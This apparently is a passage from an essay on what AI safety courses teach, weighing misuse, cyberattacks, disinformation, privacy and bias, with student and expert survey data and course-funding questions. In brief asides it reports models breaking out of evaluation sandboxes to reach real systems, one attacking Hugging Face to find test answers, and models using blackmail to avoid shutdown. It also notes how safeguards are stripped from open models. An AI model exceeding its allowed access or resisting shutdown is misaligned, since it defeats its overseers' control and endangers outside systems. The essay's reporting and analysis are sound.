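Students can use the same calculation to study everyday crime and catastrophic misuse. If most would-be scammers give up after one refusal, a safeguard that works 99% of the time prevents nearly all of their scams. That success rate is inadequate against someone seeking help with a biological weapon, who may try 300 times and need only one answer. Bias has no similar progression from everyday harm to catastrophe, because a lending model doesn't become a weapon as it becomes more unfair.

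### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, could not determine whether AI had increased the number or severity of cyberattacks. Nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out from start to finish without human help. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks.

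On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software built for red teaming. The damage ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems.

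NCSC officials wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports their judgement that AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools were also noisy, so defenders could detect them fairly easily, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

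On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a broader shift towards "largely automated" attacks. Since at least October, these attacks had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't identify the attackers or say which American agencies they had targeted. An instructor who assigns the warning should explain its title. A presidential order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", so the FBI didn't mean the superintelligence that Bostrom wrote about.

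These events make it harder to separate present misuse from catastrophic misuse because they show harm growing without any new technique. Suppose a gang can afford to attack 20 organisations a month and breaks into 5% of them, or one a month. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to a hundredth, the same budget pays for 2,000 attacks and, at the same success rate, 100 break-ins. Whether these break-ins amount to a catastrophe depends on whether the victims are hairdressers or power companies, and on how many of them rely on the same suppliers.

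Nothing the two agencies reported this autumn was a catastrophe, and someone who wants to keep the line can fairly say that patching old software is ordinary IT work, though that reply may not hold for long. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the post followed a test in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. This is consistent with the NCSC's November post, which was about what criminals were doing with cheap models rather than what the best models could do in a test. If cheap models catch up, criminals will have those abilities too.

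It has also become harder to separate misuse from misalignment. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If the testers meant the models to stay inside the exercise, these intrusions are closer to misalignment or careless containment and don't count as misuse. A class could compare one of these cases with a criminal attack and ask what would have prevented each. Controls on who can use a model might stop the criminal, but they wouldn't stop a model from reaching real systems during an authorised test.

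Most misuse sessions cover how well a developer's safeguards hold up, but the attackers this autumn often used open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that users can remove the safeguards from such models more easily and run them where no company can monitor them, and that developers can't recall them after release. A student who has studied only jailbreaks therefore knows little about the defences that mattered in these attacks, such as patching and detection, or about the decision to release a model's weights. The public warnings provide enough teaching material, so students don't need to handle the attack tools.

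### Disinformation

Safety courses tend to cover persuasion when the AI system is doing the persuading. Three of the ten suggested readings for Henderson's sociotechnical meeting at Princeton University have "manipulation" in the title, and all three concern manipulation by AI systems. One is about models that learn to manipulate people because developers optimise them for user feedback. Persuasion is closely related to catastrophic risk because a system that can persuade its supervisors is harder to control, and a government or company that could persuade millions of people might keep power indefinitely.

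Courses usually leave out the more ordinary questions about disinformation, such as why people share false stories, how platforms spread them, and what someone can do when a fake video ruins their reputation. Those questions belong more to psychology, media studies and law. Like fairness, they also lack an agreed test of success, because someone has to decide what is true and where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

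There is good evidence that AI can persuade people in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects studies that measured, in percentage points, how far people's stated beliefs moved after they read AI-written text or talked to a chatbot.

| Topic | Participants | Shift after AI content | Shift after human content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issues, written text | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
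| Political propaganda, written text | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Trivia answers, conversation | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |
| Policy issues, conversation | 76,977 | 12 | Not measured |

AI's writing was about as persuasive as people's, and the human propaganda in the second study came from real covert campaigns. AI was much more persuasive than people in the trivia conversations, but few people have strong feelings about trivia. Persuasion isn't always harmful. In another study, a short conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months.

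Larger models persuade better, but the gains come slowly. The biggest study in the table suggests a gain of about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. At that rate, another 9 points would take 100,000 times as much computing power. Developers could get there sooner by training models specifically to persuade, which the same report says can increase the effect. Tailoring messages to the individual adds about 3 points in some studies and little or nothing in others.

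Outside the laboratory, the known effect is much smaller. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their own services found little sign that people had shared the campaigns' output widely. If AI content made up 1% of all misleading content, reached as many people per item as the rest and had the same persuasive advantage as in the trivia study, it would account for just under 2% of the combined effect. Getting people to see a false story has always cost more than writing one, and in real life they also hear from the other side.

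The 1% figure counts only material that somebody flagged and recognised as AI-generated, and it may miss some because fluent text is hard to recognise. It also comes from research published before December 2025, so it can't show what happened in 2026. Still, the evidence so far shows that AI can change people's minds in experiments and that people are using it for propaganda. Nobody has shown a large effect on public opinion, so an instructor who tells students that AI has already flooded public debate with effective propaganda is going well beyond the evidence.

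Teaching students to spot fakes may not protect them. In one experiment, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people were still fooled. There is little evidence that teaching people about AI makes them harder to manipulate, and those who know a lot about it or use it often are deceived just as easily. Class time is probably better spent on the gap between the experiments and the real world. Students could take on the harder task of working out what data would show that an AI campaign had changed an election.

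### Privacy

Mass surveillance is the privacy topic that fits most easily with catastrophic risk. A government needs many loyal people to watch everyone by hand, but AI could let a small group do it. Barak listed mass surveillance as a possible topic under the effects of AI on individual freedom. At Princeton University, the suggested reading for Henderson's meeting on concentration of power included "AI-tocracy", an economics paper by Beraja and colleagues about facial recognition and political unrest in China.

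Machine unlearning, a more technical link, means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. In his list on Windows on Theory, Barak asked how to do this "for either safety or privacy", and comparing the two would make a good class. For privacy, a woman might want a chatbot to forget her home address, and for safety, a developer might want it to forget how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

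The goals sound similar but require different tests. The address is one fact, and an auditor can check whether the model still reveals it or shows other signs of having trained on her record. Knowledge of pathogens is spread across thousands of documents, and a model that has lost one fact may be able to infer it from the others. An attacker with an open model can also restore the knowledge through further training. A method that protects the woman could therefore fail against the attacker, and a method that removes general knowledge of virology could leave a particular virologist's address in the model.

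Even perfect unlearning would give the woman only part of what privacy law is meant to provide. She may also want to know how the company got her address and who else has it, and she may want compensation if a stalker used it. Safety courses usually leave out this everyday side of data protection, including consent, limits on what companies may keep, the right to see and correct one's records, and ways to complain.

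On the day the NCSC announced the rise in attacks, The Record, the news site that published Martin's article about it, also briefly reported a recent breach disclosed by McDonald's in Japan, which exposed customers' purchases and locations. Students taking only a security class would learn to ask how the attackers got in, but would miss the privacy questions of why a restaurant chain kept customers' locations, how soon it had to tell them about the breach, and what they could claim. The company might have prevented the breach with better defences or by not storing the data.

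A course that covers surveillance and unlearning includes privacy, but it doesn't replace a course on data protection. Students could finish both topics without learning that they can ask a company what data it holds about them.

### Where official bodies draw the line

Official bodies also have to choose which harms to cover. The table compares two editions of the international survey with the public statements about one national institute.

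| Harm | Survey, 2025 | Survey, 2026 | UK institute, 2023 | UK institute since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and cyberattacks | Malicious use | Malicious use | Included | Central |
| Disinformation | Malicious use | Malicious use | Included ("misinformation") | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Malfunctions | No section | Included | Outside its focus |
| Privacy | Systemic risks | No section | Not named | Not mentioned |
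| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Included | Included |

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On 14 February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

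Ten days later, Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on solutions to discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. Hazan makes the same argument for leaving fairness out of his Princeton course.

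Critics doubted that the other programmes would be enough. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to "meaningfully address" these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

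Ministers also played down how much had changed. A statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) described security risks as the priorities the team "have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, unless the staff had worked mostly on security despite a much wider official remit. Either way, the critics lost a public commitment to study bias, even if little research stopped.

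Most of the harms the institute still covers involve a criminal or a hostile state, as one would expect of a body that works with the police and intelligence agencies. The size of the harm doesn't determine what is covered. The institute kept fraud, which may cost one pensioner her savings, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, which, Kyle wrote in his letter, they "cannot afford to ignore". It dropped bias, which can affect millions of job applicants. A university course doesn't work with the police or intelligence agencies, so it needs its own reason to draw the line in the same place.

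The 2025 edition of the international survey classed bias as a malfunction, alongside loss of control. This is close to Angelou's view that a biased algorithm is a form of misalignment. That edition classed privacy as a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from using AI widely across society. The 2026 edition kept the same three categories but dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

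Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the survey, writes in the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that its focus is narrower because careful analysis is especially useful for emerging risks, where uncertainty is high. The survey is meant to complement other work, including an assessment by a United Nations scientific panel. The writers had full control over the content, and they kept labour markets and people's dependence on chatbots, neither of which is a typical security topic. Both facts make it less likely that the UK institute, which provides part of the survey's secretariat, influenced the decision to drop bias as a topic.

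Uncertainty doesn't explain the selection very well. The survey covers harms from AI-generated media even though it describes the evidence for them as now robust. Researchers are also still discovering hidden biases in models that make hiring and lending decisions, which sounds like an emerging risk. The division of labour between the survey and the UN panel is a better explanation, although it was slow to take effect. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates the panel's preliminary report to 1 July 2026, five months after the survey referred readers to the panel.

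Instructors who send students to another course to learn about fairness run the same risk, because that course may not be ready when students need it. Kyle's letter at least named the programmes that were supposed to take over the work, so members of parliament could ask about their progress. A syllabus that leaves out bias and data protection could likewise name the courses that cover them and the term when each next runs.

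## Student demand and credibility with colleagues

An instructor who isn't convinced that fairness belongs in a safety course may include it anyway because students want present-day harms covered, or because colleagues will respect the course more. Each reason needs its own evidence, since a change that pleases one group could annoy the other. Students decide whether to enrol, while colleagues decide whether the course counts towards a degree and whether it runs again.

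### What Harvard's students said

Barak's course was popular. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, 274 people filled in an interest form in autumn 2025 and about 70 took the course, roughly half of them experienced undergraduates. However, filling in a form takes little effort, and the figures don't show which topics attracted people.

In Harvard University's official evaluation, 35 students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, against a department mean of 3.99. Another 30 students didn't rate it, but they would have had to average below about 3.5 to bring the course under the department mean, so the high score probably doesn't depend on who replied. Students can evidently enjoy a safety course without a session on bias. They might have enjoyed it more with one, but nobody taught a version that included one for comparison.

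The written comments are more informative. One student who came to the course interested in present-day harms, such as algorithmic bias, environmental impact and data privacy, found the technical view of AI safety "eye-opening" and said the course had clarified how the research relates to those social concerns.

Another student wanted problem sets or more technical lectures, and found some of the existing lectures "very speculative, especially those on societal impacts". A third complained that the course took the industry's work on AI safety "as gospel" and left too little time for argument. A student, probably the same one, also asked why the class had never discussed the climate effects of language models.

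The "gospel" complaint is partly unfair to the reading list, which starts with a sceptical piece. *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* describes this first reading, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity rather than a potentially superintelligent species. But assigning it doesn't give students time to challenge a guest from an AI company in the tenth week.

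No student asked for a session on discrimination. When asked in the evaluation which aspects of AI safety mattered most, students mentioned mass misinformation, malicious users, economic effects and emotional reliance on chatbots, but not bias or privacy. The most common request about content was for more technical depth.

This doesn't rule out a session on fairness. The student who disliked speculation was objecting to lectures on how AI might change society. The hospital study also concerns society, but its data describe what a system did to patients. A problem set using those data would suit this student better than another speculative lecture.

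### Who was missing from the room

These students were self-selected. Twenty-two ticked "elective" as a reason for enrolling, and 14 ticked a degree requirement. They had also completed a technical entry task, reproducing an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes wider misbehaviour. Someone mainly interested in housing discrimination had less reason to spend a weekend on that task.

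Differences in who applies to a course can distort the apparent demand for sessions on fairness. Suppose 1,000 students are interested in AI and half of them want these sessions. If 10% of that half apply to a technical safety course, and 30% of the others do, the applicants will include 50 who want fairness sessions and 150 who don't. A survey of the class would put demand at 25%, although it is 50% among all the students interested in AI.

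The teaching staff's own survey has the same limitation. Of the 69 students, 21 replied, and the head teaching assistant used ChatGPT to summarise their answers. According to the summary, students asked for more technical rigour and more chances to question contested claims. They could want either of these whether or not they care about fairness.

Barak noticed a wider range of backgrounds than one might expect from such a filter. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he mentions scientists, engineers and law students, and says they often discussed AI's effect on society in office hours. He also worried that students learned less when the class became too philosophical. An instructor with a mixed class can't satisfy everyone by moving the whole course in one direction.

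### Surveys of other students

*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a survey of 139 people, mostly graduate students in computer science and data science, conducted between November 2024 and February 2025. Participants rated their concern about 12 named risks on a scale of 1 to 5. They then rated the risk of 10 AI applications, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, without being told which danger each one illustrated.

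| Risk | Concern when named | Application shown | Risk rating of the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4.01 | No direct match | – |
| Privacy | 3.98 | Smart-home assistant | 3.14 |
| Misinformation | 3.95 | Personalised news feed | 3.29 |
| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 | Drones that respond to threats | 3.45 |
| Job displacement | 3.69 | Factory automation | 2.82 |
| Social inequalities | 3.55 | Adaptive learning platform | 2.43 |
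| Bias | 3.37 | Job-matching platform | 3.10 |

Misuse, privacy and misinformation worried students most. Bias came last among the 11 specific risks, and only "general AI risks" scored lower. So an instructor who says that students want "present-day harms" is grouping subjects that students rank quite differently. Most safety courses already cover misuse, the top concern by this measure, but omit privacy, misinformation and bias.

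Bias did better in the second part. The job-matching platform had the fifth-highest rating of the ten applications, and the small drop from the named risk to the example could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). The drop for privacy was much larger. Students may be bored by the word "bias" but still concerned when they see software ranking job applicants. If so, a fairness session would attract more interest by starting with a case, though some students may have been thinking of the platform's other faults.

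The survey also had no question about human extinction, so it can't show whether students would put present harms ahead of catastrophe. It measured concern, not demand for teaching, and a student who worries about misuse may still prefer to read about it on their own.

*Assessing Computer Science Student Attitudes Towards AI Ethics and Policy* (2025) surveyed 117 computer science students in autumn 2024 and interviewed 13 of them. Deepfakes, misinformation and privacy were among the students' main worries, but more than 60% thought AI ethics already received enough attention. Some interviewees wanted more ethics, some thought they had too much, and others preferred a separate course.

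Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs* (2024) had earlier reported "a pressing need and a demand" for such teaching. Both findings can be true, because a minority of students is enough to fill an elective. If 15% of 800 computing students want to study fairness, 120 people want the course, which is more than took Narayanan's first ethics class at Princeton. But a compulsory week in a safety course must also be taken by students who don't want it, so modest demand for fairness is a better argument for a separate elective.

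Enrolment figures don't show which subject is more popular. Barak limited places and required an entry task, and Salleb-Aouissi's AI ethics class at Columbia, which had 32 students, ran in summer, unlike Barak's. A fair comparison would need two courses at one university, open to the same students and equally useful for their degrees.

Students outside technical subjects may want something different. The instructor in *How my students think about AI*, an online discussion from 2026, reports that these students see a misbehaving AI system as a defective product. They think companies talk of "rogue" AI to avoid blame, like a carmaker blaming faulty brakes on a rogue car.

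In a summer class, the same instructor described a hacking test at OpenAI in which a model left its closed system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. The students weren't impressed, because OpenAI had told the model to hack and it had done little damage. They already knew of suicides linked to chatbots, which made the intrusion seem minor. They were more interested in experiments where a model uses blackmail to avoid being shut down.

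A second instructor in the discussion taught *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, alongside the "normal technology" argument. Many students thought the scenario sounded like science fiction, though the case for existential risk convinced some of them. These are two teachers' impressions, and the second teacher says the teaching concentrated on the dangers. Their impressions suggest that students who haven't chosen a safety course want to know who got hurt and who was responsible. Safety instructors could answer those questions with a case of fraud or a harmful chatbot as well as one of discrimination.

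### What makes colleagues doubtful

According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the Center for AI Safety designed its 2022 online course for machine-learning researchers who might be sceptical of existential risk. For this audience, the course left out safety research with no experimental machine-learning component. It mentioned existential hazards in the introduction but left most discussion of them to the last of seven sections, after accident models, robustness, monitoring and alignment. The final assignment encouraged students to judge the arguments for themselves.

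None of the lectures in the announcement is about discrimination or privacy. The designers tried to win over researchers by using methods they would recognise rather than by covering more kinds of harm.

Even so, one reader thought parts of the course were off-topic. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an engineer from the oil and gas industry liked the accident models but couldn't see how a lecture on cyberdefence would help align AI with human values. A commenter replied that the course was for both people already worried about extinction and people interested only in the technical content, and that stressing extinction to the second group "might just turn them off". The reviewer answered that it might be better to remove the chapter on existential risk than to fill it with quotations from famous people instead of proper arguments.

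Colleagues may see any topic, including fairness, as padding if the instructor doesn't explain how it relates to the rest of the course. A superficial session may earn less respect than leaving the topic out.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, is the best recent evidence on what colleagues believe about catastrophic AI risk. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Most of the people invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% of those invited responded.

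Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, believe catastrophic risks are overstated and expect to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Those in the other see advanced AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

Many experts didn't know the vocabulary of a typical safety course. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to avoid being switched off. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

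Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the evidence is weak, so an instructor may not win colleagues over just by explaining the concepts clearly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The people who knew the term also included safety researchers, who had presumably entered the field because they already found its arguments convincing.

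Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. Their opinions hardly changed. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result still gives an instructor little reason to expect a good reading list to persuade a doubtful department.

The survey had no questions about fairness or courses, so it can't directly test the credibility claim. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought the risks were overstated and 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about. Colleagues with similar views might readily approve a session on catastrophic risk but question a whole term of it.

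### From the fringe to a popular subject

Catastrophic risk has become much more respectable in universities. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". She says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, have risen about 20-fold in three years.

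Some of that growth may reflect interest in jobs more than belief in catastrophic risk. A student can apply to MATS because AI companies hire its graduates, and a department can approve a safety course because students want those jobs. Either way, a course on catastrophic risk has less need for respectable-looking topics to protect it than it did a few years ago.

The share of colleagues who accept the risk depends heavily on the question asked. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the researchers in a survey by the group AI Impacts put the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or higher. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

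A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers a more open question, which was what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risks. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, presents the survey as evidence that most researchers aren't very concerned about these risks.

The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation because it is already happening. AI Impacts' *FAQ* criticises the second survey for its 4% response rate, compared with 15% for AI Impacts' own survey, and for not explaining clearly how it chose whom to ask. AI Impacts runs a rival survey, but these complaints are reasonable. Tech Brew (2025) adds that the fieldwork for the second survey took place in summer 2024, before reasoning models arrived, so opinions may have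 changed since.

American voters show a similar gap between believing in a risk and giving it priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A colleague who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously may still not want it to take up the whole term.

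### Which colleagues fairness might reassure

The credibility claim is most plausible for colleagues who distrust the people behind AI safety more than the topic. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) expressed that distrust in academic terms in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. In their account, web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions strengthen one another and carry the group's ideas into companies, universities and government.

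The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and only later realises how far one community has shaped these choices. It appeared in a *First Monday* special issue on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) introduces a podcast episode in which the issue's editors argue that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what can be said in mainstream computer science.

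The description is now partly out of date, since safety research has spread well beyond that community. But a colleague who accepts it could cite Harvard's course as evidence. Staff encouraged students to post their work on LessWrong, partly to help them find jobs in the field, and 18 of the 32 who answered said the course had affected their plans "quite a bit" or "very much so". Good courses in any subject influence careers, though, and many encourage students to publish.

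A required paper by a fairness researcher might reassure this colleague that students read scholars from outside the community. The course would have to leave time for disagreement, because a brief mention of the hospital algorithm could look like co-optation. Ahmed's argument is also about who produces the knowledge, so more independent guests might help as much as a change of topic.

Other colleagues could object to teaching fairness in the course. *Political Philosophy in the AI Ethics Classroom* says that many philosophy departments have offered AI ethics as a standard course for several years. A philosopher who teaches that course may regard a computer scientist's week on fairness as a poor copy of it. A colleague in computer systems may think the week takes time from technical work. Interviews with about 100 AI researchers in 2022, which Field cites, found that they preferred technical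 material written for machine-learning readers to more philosophical writing.

Fairness can also look political. The British government dropped bias from its AI institute's work, and some American politicians have tried to discredit AI safety by linking it to "wokeness". At a university under pressure from such politicians, a session on discrimination could make the course harder to defend. That may be a reason to word the session carefully, but it doesn't affect whether students should learn the subject.

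Nobody appears to have measured how real colleagues react. The closest study used a language model to play department chairs. A better, inexpensive test would give members of curriculum committees one of two syllabi at random and ask whether they would approve it. The syllabi would be identical except that one replaces two technical sessions with sessions on bias. The analysis should separate results by department, because approval from lawyers and disapproval from computer scientists could otherwise cancel out.

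Until someone does this, instructors should be wary of treating fairness as a way to earn colleagues' respect. The hospital study might impress a computer scientist mainly because students can check every step. A session on jailbreaks has the same advantage, as does an experiment on whether models behave differently when they are being tested. Covering present-day harms is therefore only one way to provide evidence to colleagues who want it.

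### Who pays for the next course

Funding could affect the syllabus more than colleagues' opinions do. The grantmaker who said they might help pay to repeat Harvard's seminar works at "cG", evidently Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy.

The foundation has supported campus work on AI risk for years. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reported that it had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work on the problem. This included more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative and a fellowship that could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year. According to Transformer, the foundation has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "transformative AI". It is also the main funder of Transformer, which has nonetheless criticised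 the field.

Harvard's project costs were small. The course reimbursed up to about $500 for each of roughly 23 final projects, or at most about $11,500, and most students used much less. Staff time was probably a bigger expense. A professor and four teaching assistants taught about 70 students, and the head assistant wrote that the course depended on staff who would give it a lot of time. A university that can't spare those people might need a grant to run such a seminar.

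The public offer doesn't require particular topics or exclude fairness, but it could still influence content because it encourages instructors to copy an existing course. The Harvard materials include assignments, grading rubrics, readings and recordings, but no session on bias. If each instructor who accepted the offer changed two of the 13 sessions, every course would keep 11 of Harvard's, and fairness would appear only where an instructor chose to write a session on it without a model to follow.

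An example from research suggests how funders could influence courses without giving orders. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper in which Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain why academics moved into one kind of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributes it to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Others find the work valuable, and neither comment is about teaching. Still, an instructor who is given a ready-made course and money to pay an assistant has a similar incentive to teach what the funder already supports.

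Refusing the money wouldn't make a course neutral, because universities and companies have priorities too. Barak's students also received credits for OpenAI's models. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so for some universities the alternative may be no safety course at all. A course with no session on fairness still teaches students more about AI's dangers than no course does.

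Before accepting a grant, an instructor can find out how much freedom it allows by asking whether the foundation would pay for a version of the course with two weeks on discrimination and a guest who thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. The instructor should get the answer in writing and put the funder's name on the syllabus, where sceptical colleagues will look for it.
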